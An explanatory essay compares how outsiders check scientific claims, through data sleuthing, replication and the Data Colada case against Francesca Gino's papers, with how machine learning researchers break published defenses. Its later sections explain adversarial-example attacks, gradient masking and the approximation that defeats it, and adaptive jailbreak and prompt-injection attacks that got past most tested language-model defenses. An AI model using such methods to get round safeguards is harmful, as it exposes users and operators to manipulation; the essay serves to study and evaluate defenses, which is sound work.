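# Hostile replication, data sleuthing and adversarial collaboration: how sciences check each other's claims, compared with the breaking of machine learning defenses

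## What outsiders can do with a published claim

Much of the checking of scientific claims happens after publication, often by people who don't know the researchers who made the claims. Data sleuths search published papers for signs of error or fabrication, without a journal or an employer asking them to. In a hostile replication, critics reanalyse or repeat a study without the cooperation of the original researchers, who expect them to be unfriendly. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, after agreeing what each side predicts. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, which studies how people can make AI models fail by choosing the models' inputs, routinely attack each other's published defenses and publish the results.

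The work needed to check a claim varies enormously. In December 2018 Guanhong Tao and three colleagues presented AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability") at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. AmI was a detector meant to protect face-recognition models from deliberately altered photographs, and the conference ranked the paper in the top 3% of submissions. Two months later Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, defeated it in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019), a paper whose entire abstract is the word "No." Building on code that the AmI team had released, he made altered photographs that fooled the unprotected face-recognition model until one also got past the detector. The attack always succeeded eventually, and the median number of attempts was 25.

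The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large attempt to repeat influential cancer experiments, tried to test a finding about glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The original researchers had reported that tumours shrank when they selectively killed blood-vessel cells that derived from the tumour itself. The replication team first needed cancer cells carrying a particular gene, with at least 80% of the cells expressing it, but never reached that level. They tried new cells, new plasmids (the rings of DNA that carry a gene into a cell) and changes that the original researchers suggested, and stopped when the costs kept rising. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) count the finding as untested rather than refuted. Across the project, completed replications took an average of 197 weeks.

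An outsider can test a published claim in roughly five ways: inspect the reported numbers and images, rerun the original analysis, vary that analysis, collect new data, or, if the claim is about software, attack the software. Researchers have long mixed up the terms for rerunning an analysis, varying it and collecting new data. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, call a claim *computationally reproducible* if others can get its results from the original data and procedures, *robust* if the results survive other reasonable choices of analysis on the same data, and *replicable* if they recur in new data. The Center for Open Science, itself a reform organisation, acknowledges in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that some of its own "Reproducibility Projects" collected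 new data, which makes them replications.

### Inspecting the numbers and images

Forensic statistics tests whether a paper's reported numbers, or a posted data file, could have arisen in the way the paper describes. It requires little more than the paper. Suppose 20 people each rate something with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the reported average is 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so their average has to be a multiple of 0.05, and 3.47 isn't one. Something is wrong, though it may be only a typing error or a participant who skipped the question.

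Outsiders can also check a paper's figures, a practice called image forensics. They look for an image that appears twice, perhaps rotated or stretched, under labels that describe different experiments. Software now helps with this search. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists AI detection of image falsification among the developments that prompted its revision.

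A careful fabricator can invent numbers that add up, and critics can test only what is published. For 53 of the 193 experiments that the cancer project selected, the original papers contained only representative images or graphs.

### Rerunning and varying the analysis

To rerun an analysis, a critic needs the data and, preferably, the code. Authors increasingly post the two together as a *replication package*, but many still post neither. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Miske and colleagues sampled 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and found that 24% had data available. They tested 143 papers and reproduced about 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that analysts precisely reproduced 77% of the papers with both data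 and code, but only 11% of those for which they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

Brodeur and colleagues found a rate of 85% in 110 recent articles, all from leading journals that require authors to share their materials. They regard this as an optimistic upper bound.

A successful rerun shows that the posted files produce the published numbers, but it also repeats any mistakes in those files. Finding the mistakes requires reading the code as well as running it. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies they examined, including major ones such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabelled treatment variable.

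Varying the analysis, or running *robustness checks*, requires the same package and some knowledge of the subject. The critic might drop extreme cases, add a control variable or measure the outcome differently. Raw data help because authors make many of their choices while cleaning the data, but only about 30% of the articles in Brodeur's sample came with raw data and cleaning code. These checks can expose a conclusion that depends on one choice, possibly an unreported one. In the same sample, 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction under such checks.

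The SCORE programme, a US-funded project on the credibility of social science, gave each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. The Center for Open Science reports that only 34% of the reanalyses gave a result within a narrow range of the original, though 74% led to the same conclusion as the original paper.

Robustness checks can also mislead in the critic's favour. Someone who wants a result to disappear can keep trying specifications until it does, and report only that one. Brodeur and colleagues warned their teams against this, and asked for variations that made sense as tests of the original question.

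### Collecting new data

A result can come from genuine data and correct code and still be due to chance, or to researchers running several experiments and publishing the one that worked. A new experiment can reveal such a fault, but rerunning the same code on the same data cannot.

Repeating an experiment also requires the most of the critic. Errington and colleagues could not design a protocol for any of the 193 cancer experiments from the original paper alone, and had to ask its authors for details. For 136 experiments they also needed cell lines, antibodies, mice or other materials that they could not buy or order from a repository, and authors offered to share for 94. Offers didn't always help. One group agreed to send a plasmid, but more than a year later the institutions had still not completed the legal agreement for the transfer, so the replicators rebuilt the plasmid themselves.

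In the social sciences, a study may need only a questionnaire or a task on a screen, and teams have replicated studies on a much larger scale. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. They found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151 of them, about 55%.

A failed replication is often hard to interpret. The original result may be false, the second team may have departed from the method without noticing, or the effect may depend on some condition that neither team recognised. Errington and colleagues saw how easily people turn to the last explanation. In one study, reviewers did not object beforehand to the use of different cell lines from the same type of cancer, but after the replication failed to find a significant effect, they gave the cell lines as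 the reason.

### Attacking a released system

A claim that a piece of software withstands manipulation invites a different kind of test, in which the critic tries to manipulate it. Most of the research on this concerns images. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. The textbook case is a photograph of a panda that a model labels a gibbon, although to a person it still looks like the same panda. In the notation of Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, a classifier $f$ should give an image $x$ its true label $y$. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq y$, and usually has to keep the size of $\delta$ below a stated limit $\epsilon$. Without the limit the exercise would be trivial, since the attacker could swap in a different picture. (Tao's team had left theirs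 out of the paper, and Carlini had to ask them for it.)

Current models are still vulnerable to altered images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph of a death cap, one of the world's most poisonous mushrooms, so that it would resemble an edible oyster mushroom to a model. They then asked the chatbot Grok to confirm a forager's recommendation, and it did. To make such an image, a program calculates which way to nudge each pixel so that a model's internal representation of the photograph moves towards that of an oyster mushroom. It makes the nudge, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats this thousands of times. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Grok's internals, so they did the calculation on freely available models, and the altered images also worked on the commercial ones.

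A *defense* is a method meant to keep a model behaving correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Some designers train the model on altered images, some add a detector that rejects suspicious ones, such as AmI, and others try to clean the image before the model processes it. Because each of these changes the attacker's problem, a fair test requires an *adaptive attack*, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, by someone who exploits knowledge of it. Against a detector, for example, the attacker searches for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. Withstanding a list of older attacks is a much weaker test, which *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes as robustness to a "frozen" attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr,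 Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that no single strategy worked against every defense and that each attack had to be carefully fitted. By 2025, however, AI agents could break 37% of the real-world defenses in *AutoAdvExBench* without a person doing the fitting.

A follow-up to the AmI case shows why the definition matters. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, repeated Carlini's attack and confirmed his result, a detection rate of zero, at the detector's default setting. When they changed one number in the detector from 60 to 5, it caught all the photographs that had slipped through, and they concluded that AmI can still detect the attack. But those photographs had been made to fool the detector at its old setting, and an adaptive attacker would have searched for new ones that fooled it at the new setting. Ma and colleagues also gave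 no false alarm rate at the new setting, so readers can't tell whether the detector was rejecting ordinary photographs too. Their stronger finding is that AmI's performance depends heavily on a setting that the original paper had not properly explained.

To test a machine learning defense, a critic needs the paper, working code, a trained model and some computing power. The main difficulty is getting the code to run. Carlini and colleagues spent a few hours on each implementation from 211 defense papers with public code, and got those of 46 papers to run. Outdated software libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. A successful attack produces inputs, within the stated limit, on which the defense fails. If the attack doesn't succeed, that proves little, because the critic may have done it badly.

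### Misconduct and honest error

A critic who finds an impossible average or a repeated picture still knows little about how the fault got there, but whether it legally counts as misconduct depends heavily on that. In US research with Public Health Service support, *research misconduct* means fabrication (inventing data), falsification (manipulating or leaving out data so that the record misleads) or plagiarism. The rule excludes "honest error or differences of opinion", as quoted in the trade newsletter Report on Research Compliance (2024). The person must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* explains that "recklessly" in the rule means with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

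A researcher who pastes the wrong photograph into a figure while assembling dozens of them has made an honest error. If she knows that the photograph shows a different experiment, it is falsification. If a colleague had warned her that the folder was mislabelled and she used it without looking, an investigator might well call it reckless. The published figure is identical in all three cases. The draft rule defined "honest error", but the department removed the definition from the final rule, as Epstein Becker Green's *Redline of the Final Rule Revising the PHS Policies on Research Misconduct*, a law firm's comparison of the two texts, shows.

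An accusation of fraud carries a burden of proof that a correction does not. Evidence about intent is usually in original files, e-mails and testimony, which outsiders can seldom demand.

### What peer reviewers see

Before publication, a journal or conference normally asks a few experts to judge the manuscript, but these peer reviewers usually make none of the five checks. Brodeur and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely see the data and code, so they cannot rerun the analysis. They often request robustness checks, but the authors carry these out and report the results. Repeating a laboratory experiment would take a reviewer months or years, and testing a defense would require writing and debugging an attack. Some reviewers inspect the numbers and images, but most assume the data are genuine and judge whether the argument holds and matters.

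All 53 papers in the cancer project had appeared in journals, 50 of them in the *Nature*, *Cell* and *Science* families, but their methods sections lacked the detail needed to repeat the selected experiments. NeurIPS reviewers singled out AmI for praise although, as Carlini complained, the paper made no specific robustness claim for an attacker to test. By contrast, some economics and political science journals employ data editors who rerun the authors' code before publication, but only a small number of journals in those fields even require data and code.

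That leaves most of the checking to outsiders, and eight cases show them at work under very different conditions:

- Machine learning researchers break each other's published defenses as a matter of course.
- Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, questioned data in papers by Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, who has denied misconduct.
- Sholto David, a biologist, reported problems with images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute.
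- Critics challenged two economics papers, one of which contained a spreadsheet error while the other ended in retraction.
- The Institute for Replication, which led the study by Brodeur and colleagues, recruits researchers to reproduce recent papers at one-day "replication games".
- The cancer project and repeated attacks on AI models put a price on checking.
- Neuroscientists with rival theories of consciousness agreed to test them together.
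- Two machine learning defenses set the attackers and the defenders arguing over what the attacks had shown.

Why did outside attack become routine in one of these fields but remain slow, uncommon and sometimes risky for the critic in most of the others?

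## Published machine learning defenses and the researchers who break them

In four papers between 2017 and 2025, researchers attacked 44 published defenses and found 42 of them weaker than their designers had believed. Nicholas Carlini, who defeated AmI, co-wrote all four. Three of the papers concern images or sound, date from 2020 or earlier, and are now of historical interest. The fourth concerns defenses for language models, and other researchers were still extending it in 2026.

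### Ten detectors

By 2017 several teams had given up on making models label altered images correctly and were instead building detectors to flag them, which looked easier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested the ten methods described in the first seven papers to propose such detectors. The tests used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten categories, such as trucks and aeroplanes).

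In the first test, the attacker didn't know that a detector was there. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the detectors' designers had, and six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected. One of them, which monitors the inner layers of the classifier, had caught 99% of the images made with two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

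They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. An attack of this kind is a search for an image that gets a good score, so they changed the score to penalise any image the detector would catch. They got past all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Getting the score right took work, and their first attempt against one detector failed, with 60% of the altered images still caught.

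One detector had looked good because of an accident in the data. In the digit pictures, nearly every pixel along the border is exactly zero, and the detector was picking up faint marks that the usual attacks left there. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no blank border, and the difference between natural and altered images disappeared on that dataset.

### Masked gradients

Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner next examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They tested nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, leaving out two that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed protection only against attackers without such access. Seven of the nine depended on the same flaw, a form of *gradient masking*, and the researchers defeated six of these completely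 and one partly.

The standard attack slightly changes each pixel in the direction that raises the model's error. It finds that direction from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error rises as each pixel gets brighter. A defense masks the gradient when it makes these rates useless for the search, even though images that fool the model still exist within the attacker's limit.

Rounding is the simplest way to do it. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8, and the defense rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the picture to the classifier.

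1. A pixel has brightness 108, which the defense rounds to 96.
2. The attack works out what a tiny increase would do. A brightness of 108.1 also rounds to 96, so the classifier receives the same picture and its error stays the same. The slope is zero.
3. Almost every other pixel gives zero too. The attack has no direction to move in and stalls at the original picture. A designer who runs only this attack will conclude that the model is robust.
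4. An attacker who knows about the rounding also knows that it barely changes the picture. When she computes slopes, she therefore pretends that the rounding isn't there and uses the classifier's own slope at 96. Say that it is positive, so a brighter pixel would raise the error.
5. She brightens the pixel step by step, with the real defense still running. At 113 the pixel rounds to 128. She has changed it by 5, and the classifier receives a change of 32.

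A pixel that starts at 100 can't reach the next multiple within the limit, but a photograph has thousands of pixels and the attacker needs only some of them.

In symbols, let $L$ be the classifier's error and $g$ the rounding. The chain rule gives the slope for one pixel as

$$\frac{d}{dx}L(g(x)) = L'(g(x))\cdot g'(x) = L'(g(x))\cdot 0 = 0.$$

The attacker replaces $g'(x)$ with 1, because $g(x)\approx x$, and is left with $L'(g(x))$, which is usually not zero. Athalye's team call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. One of the defenses they used it against reduced the number of brightness levels much as $g$ does.

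Other defenses used randomness to mask the gradient. If a defense resizes and pads each picture at random, the gradient changes from one run to the next, and an attack that follows the gradient from a single run can't keep a consistent direction. The designers of one such defense dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye's team averaged the gradients over many runs and reduced the defense's *robust accuracy* from 32.8% to zero. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit.

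A designer can check for signs of a masked gradient. An attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than one without it, and an attack with no limit on how much it changes the input should always succeed. If either check fails, the attack is probably at fault, and the defense has not yet had a real test.

### Thirteen more, after the warning

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defenses were better, they picked thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They weakened all thirteen. The designers of twelve acknowledged this, and the other team didn't reply.

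The table gives some of the results from 2018 and 2020. Readers can compare each claim with its outcome, but not one defense with another, because the data and the attacker's limit vary from row to row.

| Defense | Re-tested | Claimed robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (recodes each pixel as a row of ones and zeros) | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (compress, crop or rebuild the picture) | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
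| PixelDefend (redraws the picture to resemble the training data) | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners Take All (keeps only the largest values in each layer) | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (combines many yes-or-no classifiers) | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (trains several models to differ) | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference (blends the picture with others) | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
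| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per class) | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Several of these defenses could be broken without a clever attack. The ensemble's designers had run the usual attack for only ten steps. When Tramèr's team tripled the step size, accuracy dropped from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, with 250 steps 10%, and with three attempts per picture 7%. A different attack, also already published, eliminated the remaining accuracy.

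The code for the error-correcting defense applied an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically but produce unstable gradients on a computer. The designers had considered gradient masking and argued that their results ruled it out. Yet they also reported nearly 40% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel's brightness by half the full range, which is enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square that no classifier could label.

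Mixup inference shows how a defense can keep a respectable score while adding nothing, because the same model without the blending already scored 42.5%.

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay on the project, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected to find undeniable progress. He was most worried by defenses failing in the old way even though their papers argued at length that they weren't. He blamed this partly on the difficulty of the tests and partly on a shortage of qualified reviewers for the 50 to 100 defenses submitted to each big conference. He also pointed out that someone who has spent six months building a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, since success would leave nothing to publish.

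### Language models

Defenses for language models deal with two main threats. In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an e-mail, to make the model act against its user.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, picked twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, and some train the model on known attacks. Others filter the model's input or output, or run a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The designers had typically tested their defenses on a fixed list of old attack texts, or with general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing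 worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

They used four families of attack, all of which propose a text, score the result, keep what looks promising and try again:

- *Gradient-based attacks* carry the image method over to text. They are unreliable, because an attacker can't nudge a word by a small amount as she can a pixel.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that work.
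- *Search* has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts over many rounds.
- *Human red-teaming* leaves the job to people.

Attack success rates rose above 90% against most of the defenses. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. For two defenses that add text to the prompt, it rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden task and compares the two runs. Attacks on it succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about it and in 95% when the attacker knew its design.

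For the human attacks, the team held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. People and the automated search both attacked 29 of the same combinations of model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison somewhat favors the people, because it pools everyone's attempts but gives the search a single run. Still, the best individual to try all 29 succeeded on 75%. With images, by contrast, simple programs had been far better than any person at finding attacks.

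The figures above 90% also depend on the model behind the defense. Nasr and colleagues ran many of their tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office tasks and some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent and no defense, the search succeeded 75% of the time. PIGuard lowered that to 49%, and Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the text with special symbols, lowered it to 47%. These two defenses may therefore have helped, although the team expects that a bigger budget would overcome them. The benchmark's own fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so testing a new defense against it would have given a perfect result even if the defense did nothing.

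Later studies reach similar conclusions, with less dramatic numbers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that Zhan and colleagues had separately bypassed eight prompt-injection defenses in 2025, each with a success rate above 50%. *PIArena* (2026), a shared testing platform, found that defenses that do well on one benchmark often fail on others, and that an adaptive attack outperformed fixed attacks against nearly all the defenses.

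*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) re-tested several defenses, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. On one small model, the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second model, the gap was about half as large. These rates are lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported, which could be because the models and attacker were different. The paper also proposes its own defense, so its authors have an interest in finding the others weak.

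The old flaw has also turned up in privacy research. In a model inversion attack, an attacker reconstructs private training data from a trained model. Designers of defenses had changed the gradients that these attacks rely on, then tested the defenses against fixed attacks. Simple adaptations let the attacks recover substantially more data, and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) concludes that the field "has recreated a problem familiar from adversarial examples".

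### How the attackers chose their targets

The 95% failure rate (42 out of 44) doesn't apply to defenses in general, because the attackers chose what to attack. Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers with a deliberately loose filter and found 1,652 that might propose a defense for images. By early 2025 they could count just over thirty published defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. Most of the others have probably never faced a serious outside attack. Attackers also have a reason to choose targets that look breakable. Carlini and colleagues say that researchers seldom regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to collect several that fail together.

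Some of the four studies are more exposed to this problem than others. The 2017 study took the earliest papers on detection, regardless of content, and the 2018 study took a whole category from one conference, so seven out of nine is the actual rate for that category in that year. In 2020 the attackers did choose which thirteen defenses to study, but they chose before they knew the results and reported every one. They had expected one of the defenses, asymmetrical adversarial training, to survive.

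The 2025 selection is harder to interpret. In their AgentDojo tests, Nasr and colleagues skipped "plan-then-execute" defenses, in which the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. They explain that their attack was bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios, because planted instructions can't change an existing plan, and that these defenses suit only a limited set of tasks. Those are fair reasons, but the twelve defeated defenses came from a group that excluded some of the strongest candidates.

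Selection can also make defenses look stronger than they are on average. Most of the image defenses had passed peer review at competitive conferences, and Carlini says that many others have obvious flaws and never get that far, so a random sample might have done worse.

Stronger attacks would not expose every inflated claim either. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined how researchers credit a guardrail, a safety layer around a language model, with refusals that come from the model itself. With the same attack, prompts and guardrail, the measured benefit was significant in either three of four settings or none, depending only on which text the evaluators let the guardrail read.

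### Defenses that held, and what they cost

The two defenses that survived in 2018 were both forms of *adversarial training*. The main version, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct label for each altered picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(x+\delta;\,y;\,F_\theta)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$, within the limit $\epsilon$, that gives the model $F_\theta$ its largest error $\ell$. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error. Athalye's team reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47% but could not refute the paper's claims. The designers of the other defense that held up had run a strong attack on it themselves and claimed only 16%. Athalye's team measured 15%.

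Adversarial training also proved more robust alone than when combined with thermometer encoding or k-Winners Take All. The headline figures for both defenses came from versions that included adversarial training, but the designers had trained against attacks too weak to find the worst case.

Even so, 47% means an attacker succeeds on more than half of the pictures, whereas an ordinary model labels 95% of unaltered ones correctly. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2026, write that adversarial training still holds up in tests. But it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against kinds of change left out of the training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

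*Certified defenses* come with a proof. In the best-known kind, randomized smoothing, the classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and picks the most common label. The proof guarantees that no change to the picture below a certain size can alter the result, except for a small, known chance of error because the number of copies is finite. An attacker can't break this without finding a mistake in the proof or the code. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, the guaranteed size is typically smaller than changes that people already fail to notice, and labeling so many copies takes a lot of computing.

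For language models, the more promising results come from controls outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, adapting over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the filter only had to stop the model from giving away embedded secrets, and a leaked secret is easier to check for than a harmful action.

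*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. The attack success rate was 4.2% before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. The test was very small (n = 3) and covered only one defense.

These controls can also interfere with legitimate work. AgentDyn, a benchmark with more realistic tasks, found that Progent blocks too much. Filters built from models have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its AgentDojo tasks without a defense, but 39% with PIGuard, one such filter.

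## Data Colada and the Francesca Gino papers

Nearly all the designers whose defenses Tramèr's team weakened accepted the results. In behavioural science, by contrast, a dispute over four papers co-authored by Francesca Gino began in 2021 and is still in court. Gino, who studied honesty and ethical behaviour, was a professor at Harvard Business School until 2025. Harvard concluded that she had committed research misconduct, but she has denied it throughout.

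In 2021, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, the business-school professors who write Data Colada, examined several of Gino's studies with a team of early-career researchers. Those researchers chose to stay anonymous, according to *Data Falsificada (Part 4)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023). That fall, by their account, the three professors sent Harvard a private 18-page report on the four studies where they thought the evidence of fraud was strongest.

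Harvard investigated for about a year and a half and hired an outside forensic firm. Its report ran to 1,288 pages. *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada* (Byrne, 2024) recounts that a three-person committee found Gino responsible for misconduct in 2023, and that the school's dean, Srikant Datar, put her on unpaid leave and banned her from campus. Harvard also asked journals to retract three of the papers. A journal had already retracted the fourth.

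The bloggers published their evidence only then, in four posts between June 17 and June 30, 2023. They normally ask authors for comments before posting, but this time they didn't, reasoning that Harvard had presumably vetted the claims and the retraction requests had already gone out.

### Rows out of order

The first post, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023), concerns a 2012 paper which reported that people cheat less if they sign an honesty pledge at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In the paper's first experiment, 101 people had five minutes to solve 20 puzzles, for a dollar each. They counted their own correct answers, threw away their worksheets, and filled in a tax form with their earnings and travel costs. Each worksheet carried an identifier, so the researchers could find out who had overclaimed. Of the people who signed at the bottom, 79% had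 exaggerated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. People who signed at the bottom claimed an average of $9.62 in travel costs, and those who signed at the top claimed $5.27.

Outsiders could examine the data only because of a later replication. Kristal and colleagues (2020), a team that included the original authors, found no benefit from signing first and posted the old data file along with their own.

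The rows in that file are grouped by experimental condition and, within each group, nearly sorted by participant number. Simonsohn and colleagues flagged eight rows in the two groups that signed. Two adjacent rows had the same participant number, 49, and identical demographic details. The other six were at the boundary between the groups, with participants 51, 12 and 101 at the end of one and 7, 91 and 52 at the start of the other. The bloggers knew of no way to sort the data that would give this order, so they concluded that someone had moved rows or changed numbers by hand.

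That could still have been a clerical slip, but a slip would not be expected to favour the hypothesis. The travel claims in all eight rows were among the most extreme in their group, and all were in the predicted direction. A t-test compares the difference between two groups' averages with the variation within the groups. With only eight rows, a t-value of about 2.45 would be statistically significant, and these rows gave 21.92.

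The bloggers then looked inside the spreadsheet. An Excel file is really a bundle of smaller files, and one of them, called calcChain, lists the cells that contain formulas in the order in which Excel calculates them. It can preserve traces of an earlier layout:

1. Someone enters formulas in rows 2 to 10, from the top down. The list runs 2, 3, 4 and so on.
2. She drags row 7 to row 12. Excel changes the row's address in the list but not its place, so the list now runs 5, 6, 12, 8, 9.
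3. A later reader finds 12 between 6 and 8, and infers that this row used to be row 7.

For the six rows at the boundary, the list suggested these moves:

| Row | Participant | Group in the posted file | Earlier position suggested by calcChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 51 | Signed at top | No signature, between participants 50 and 53 |
| 68 | 12 | Signed at top | Signed at bottom, between 8 and 13 |
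| 69 | 101 | Signed at top | Probably no signature |
| 70 | 7 | Signed at bottom | No signature, between 3 and 10 |
| 71 | 91 | Signed at bottom | Signed at bottom, between 90 and 92 |
| 72 | 52 | Signed at bottom | No signature, between 50 and 53 |

Five of the six rows seem to have changed groups. This evidence is persuasive because calcChain contains no participant numbers, yet it puts five of the rows exactly where their numbers would fit. Participant 91 apparently moved within the same group, which would not have affected the result, and the bloggers acknowledged that they might be misreading that entry.

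### Gino's rebuttal and the earlier file

In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino disputes every step and accuses the bloggers of choosing rows that suited them. The group that signed at the bottom begins with participants 7, 91, 52, 5, 8 and 13. The bloggers treated 7 as out of place, but she keeps 7 and treats 5 as out of place, which is equally possible. They also left out a second pair of rows that share a participant number, 13, and the whole group that signed nothing. She considers ten rows irregular across all three groups, and when she tested those rows, the effect was not significant (p = .099). The paper's findings still held without them, so she asks why she would have tampered with them.

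She points out that Microsoft describes calcChain only as the order in which Excel last calculated the cells. Sorting a table or dragging a formula down a column can rearrange it, and Excel can also rearrange it on its own. By her count, 67 of the 101 rows have at least one entry out of order. This is a good reason not to treat every irregularity in calcChain as tampering, but it doesn't explain why so many of the suspicious rows trace back to the one position, often in another group, that matches their participant number.

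Gino hypothesizes that assistants stacked the paper forms by group and typed them in, with a few forms out of order, and that someone handed out the same number card twice. She says she doesn't know why only a few rows were affected.

The posted file alone probably couldn't have settled this. But Harvard got an earlier version from the research assistant who had worked on the study, and its forensic firm compared the two. Gino attached the resulting retraction requests to her lawsuit, which made them public, and Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) checked their suspicions against them in *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5*. The firm could match 90 of the 101 rows between the two files by participant and group. The bloggers had flagged eight participant numbers, including one in the group that signed nothing, and all eight were among the 11 rows that didn't match. They put the odds of doing that by luck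 at about one in a billion.

The comparison also weakens the charge of cherry-picking. The assistant's file already had two participants numbered 13 but only one numbered 49, so the bloggers had been right to treat the duplicate 13 as a probable typing error. Gino's argument about motive is weaker too. The firm reported unexplained changes in 52% of the responses, far more than the bloggers had spotted, so removing ten rows would leave dozens of altered ones in the analysis.

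The firm found large discrepancies in the other three studies too:

- In a 2015 paper, students wanted cleaning products more after arguing against their own opinion. The bloggers had noticed that 20 participants gave their class year as "Harvard". The firm could not trace 25 rows to any survey file, and in the original survey data the effect disappeared.
- In a 2014 paper, people who cheated were more creative afterwards. An earlier spreadsheet had some values highlighted in grey, and in the later version those values had changed from 0 to 1.
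- In a 2020 paper, people rated how morally impure a networking event made them feel, and also described it in a few words. Some of the ratings contradicted the words. The firm found 168 altered rows.

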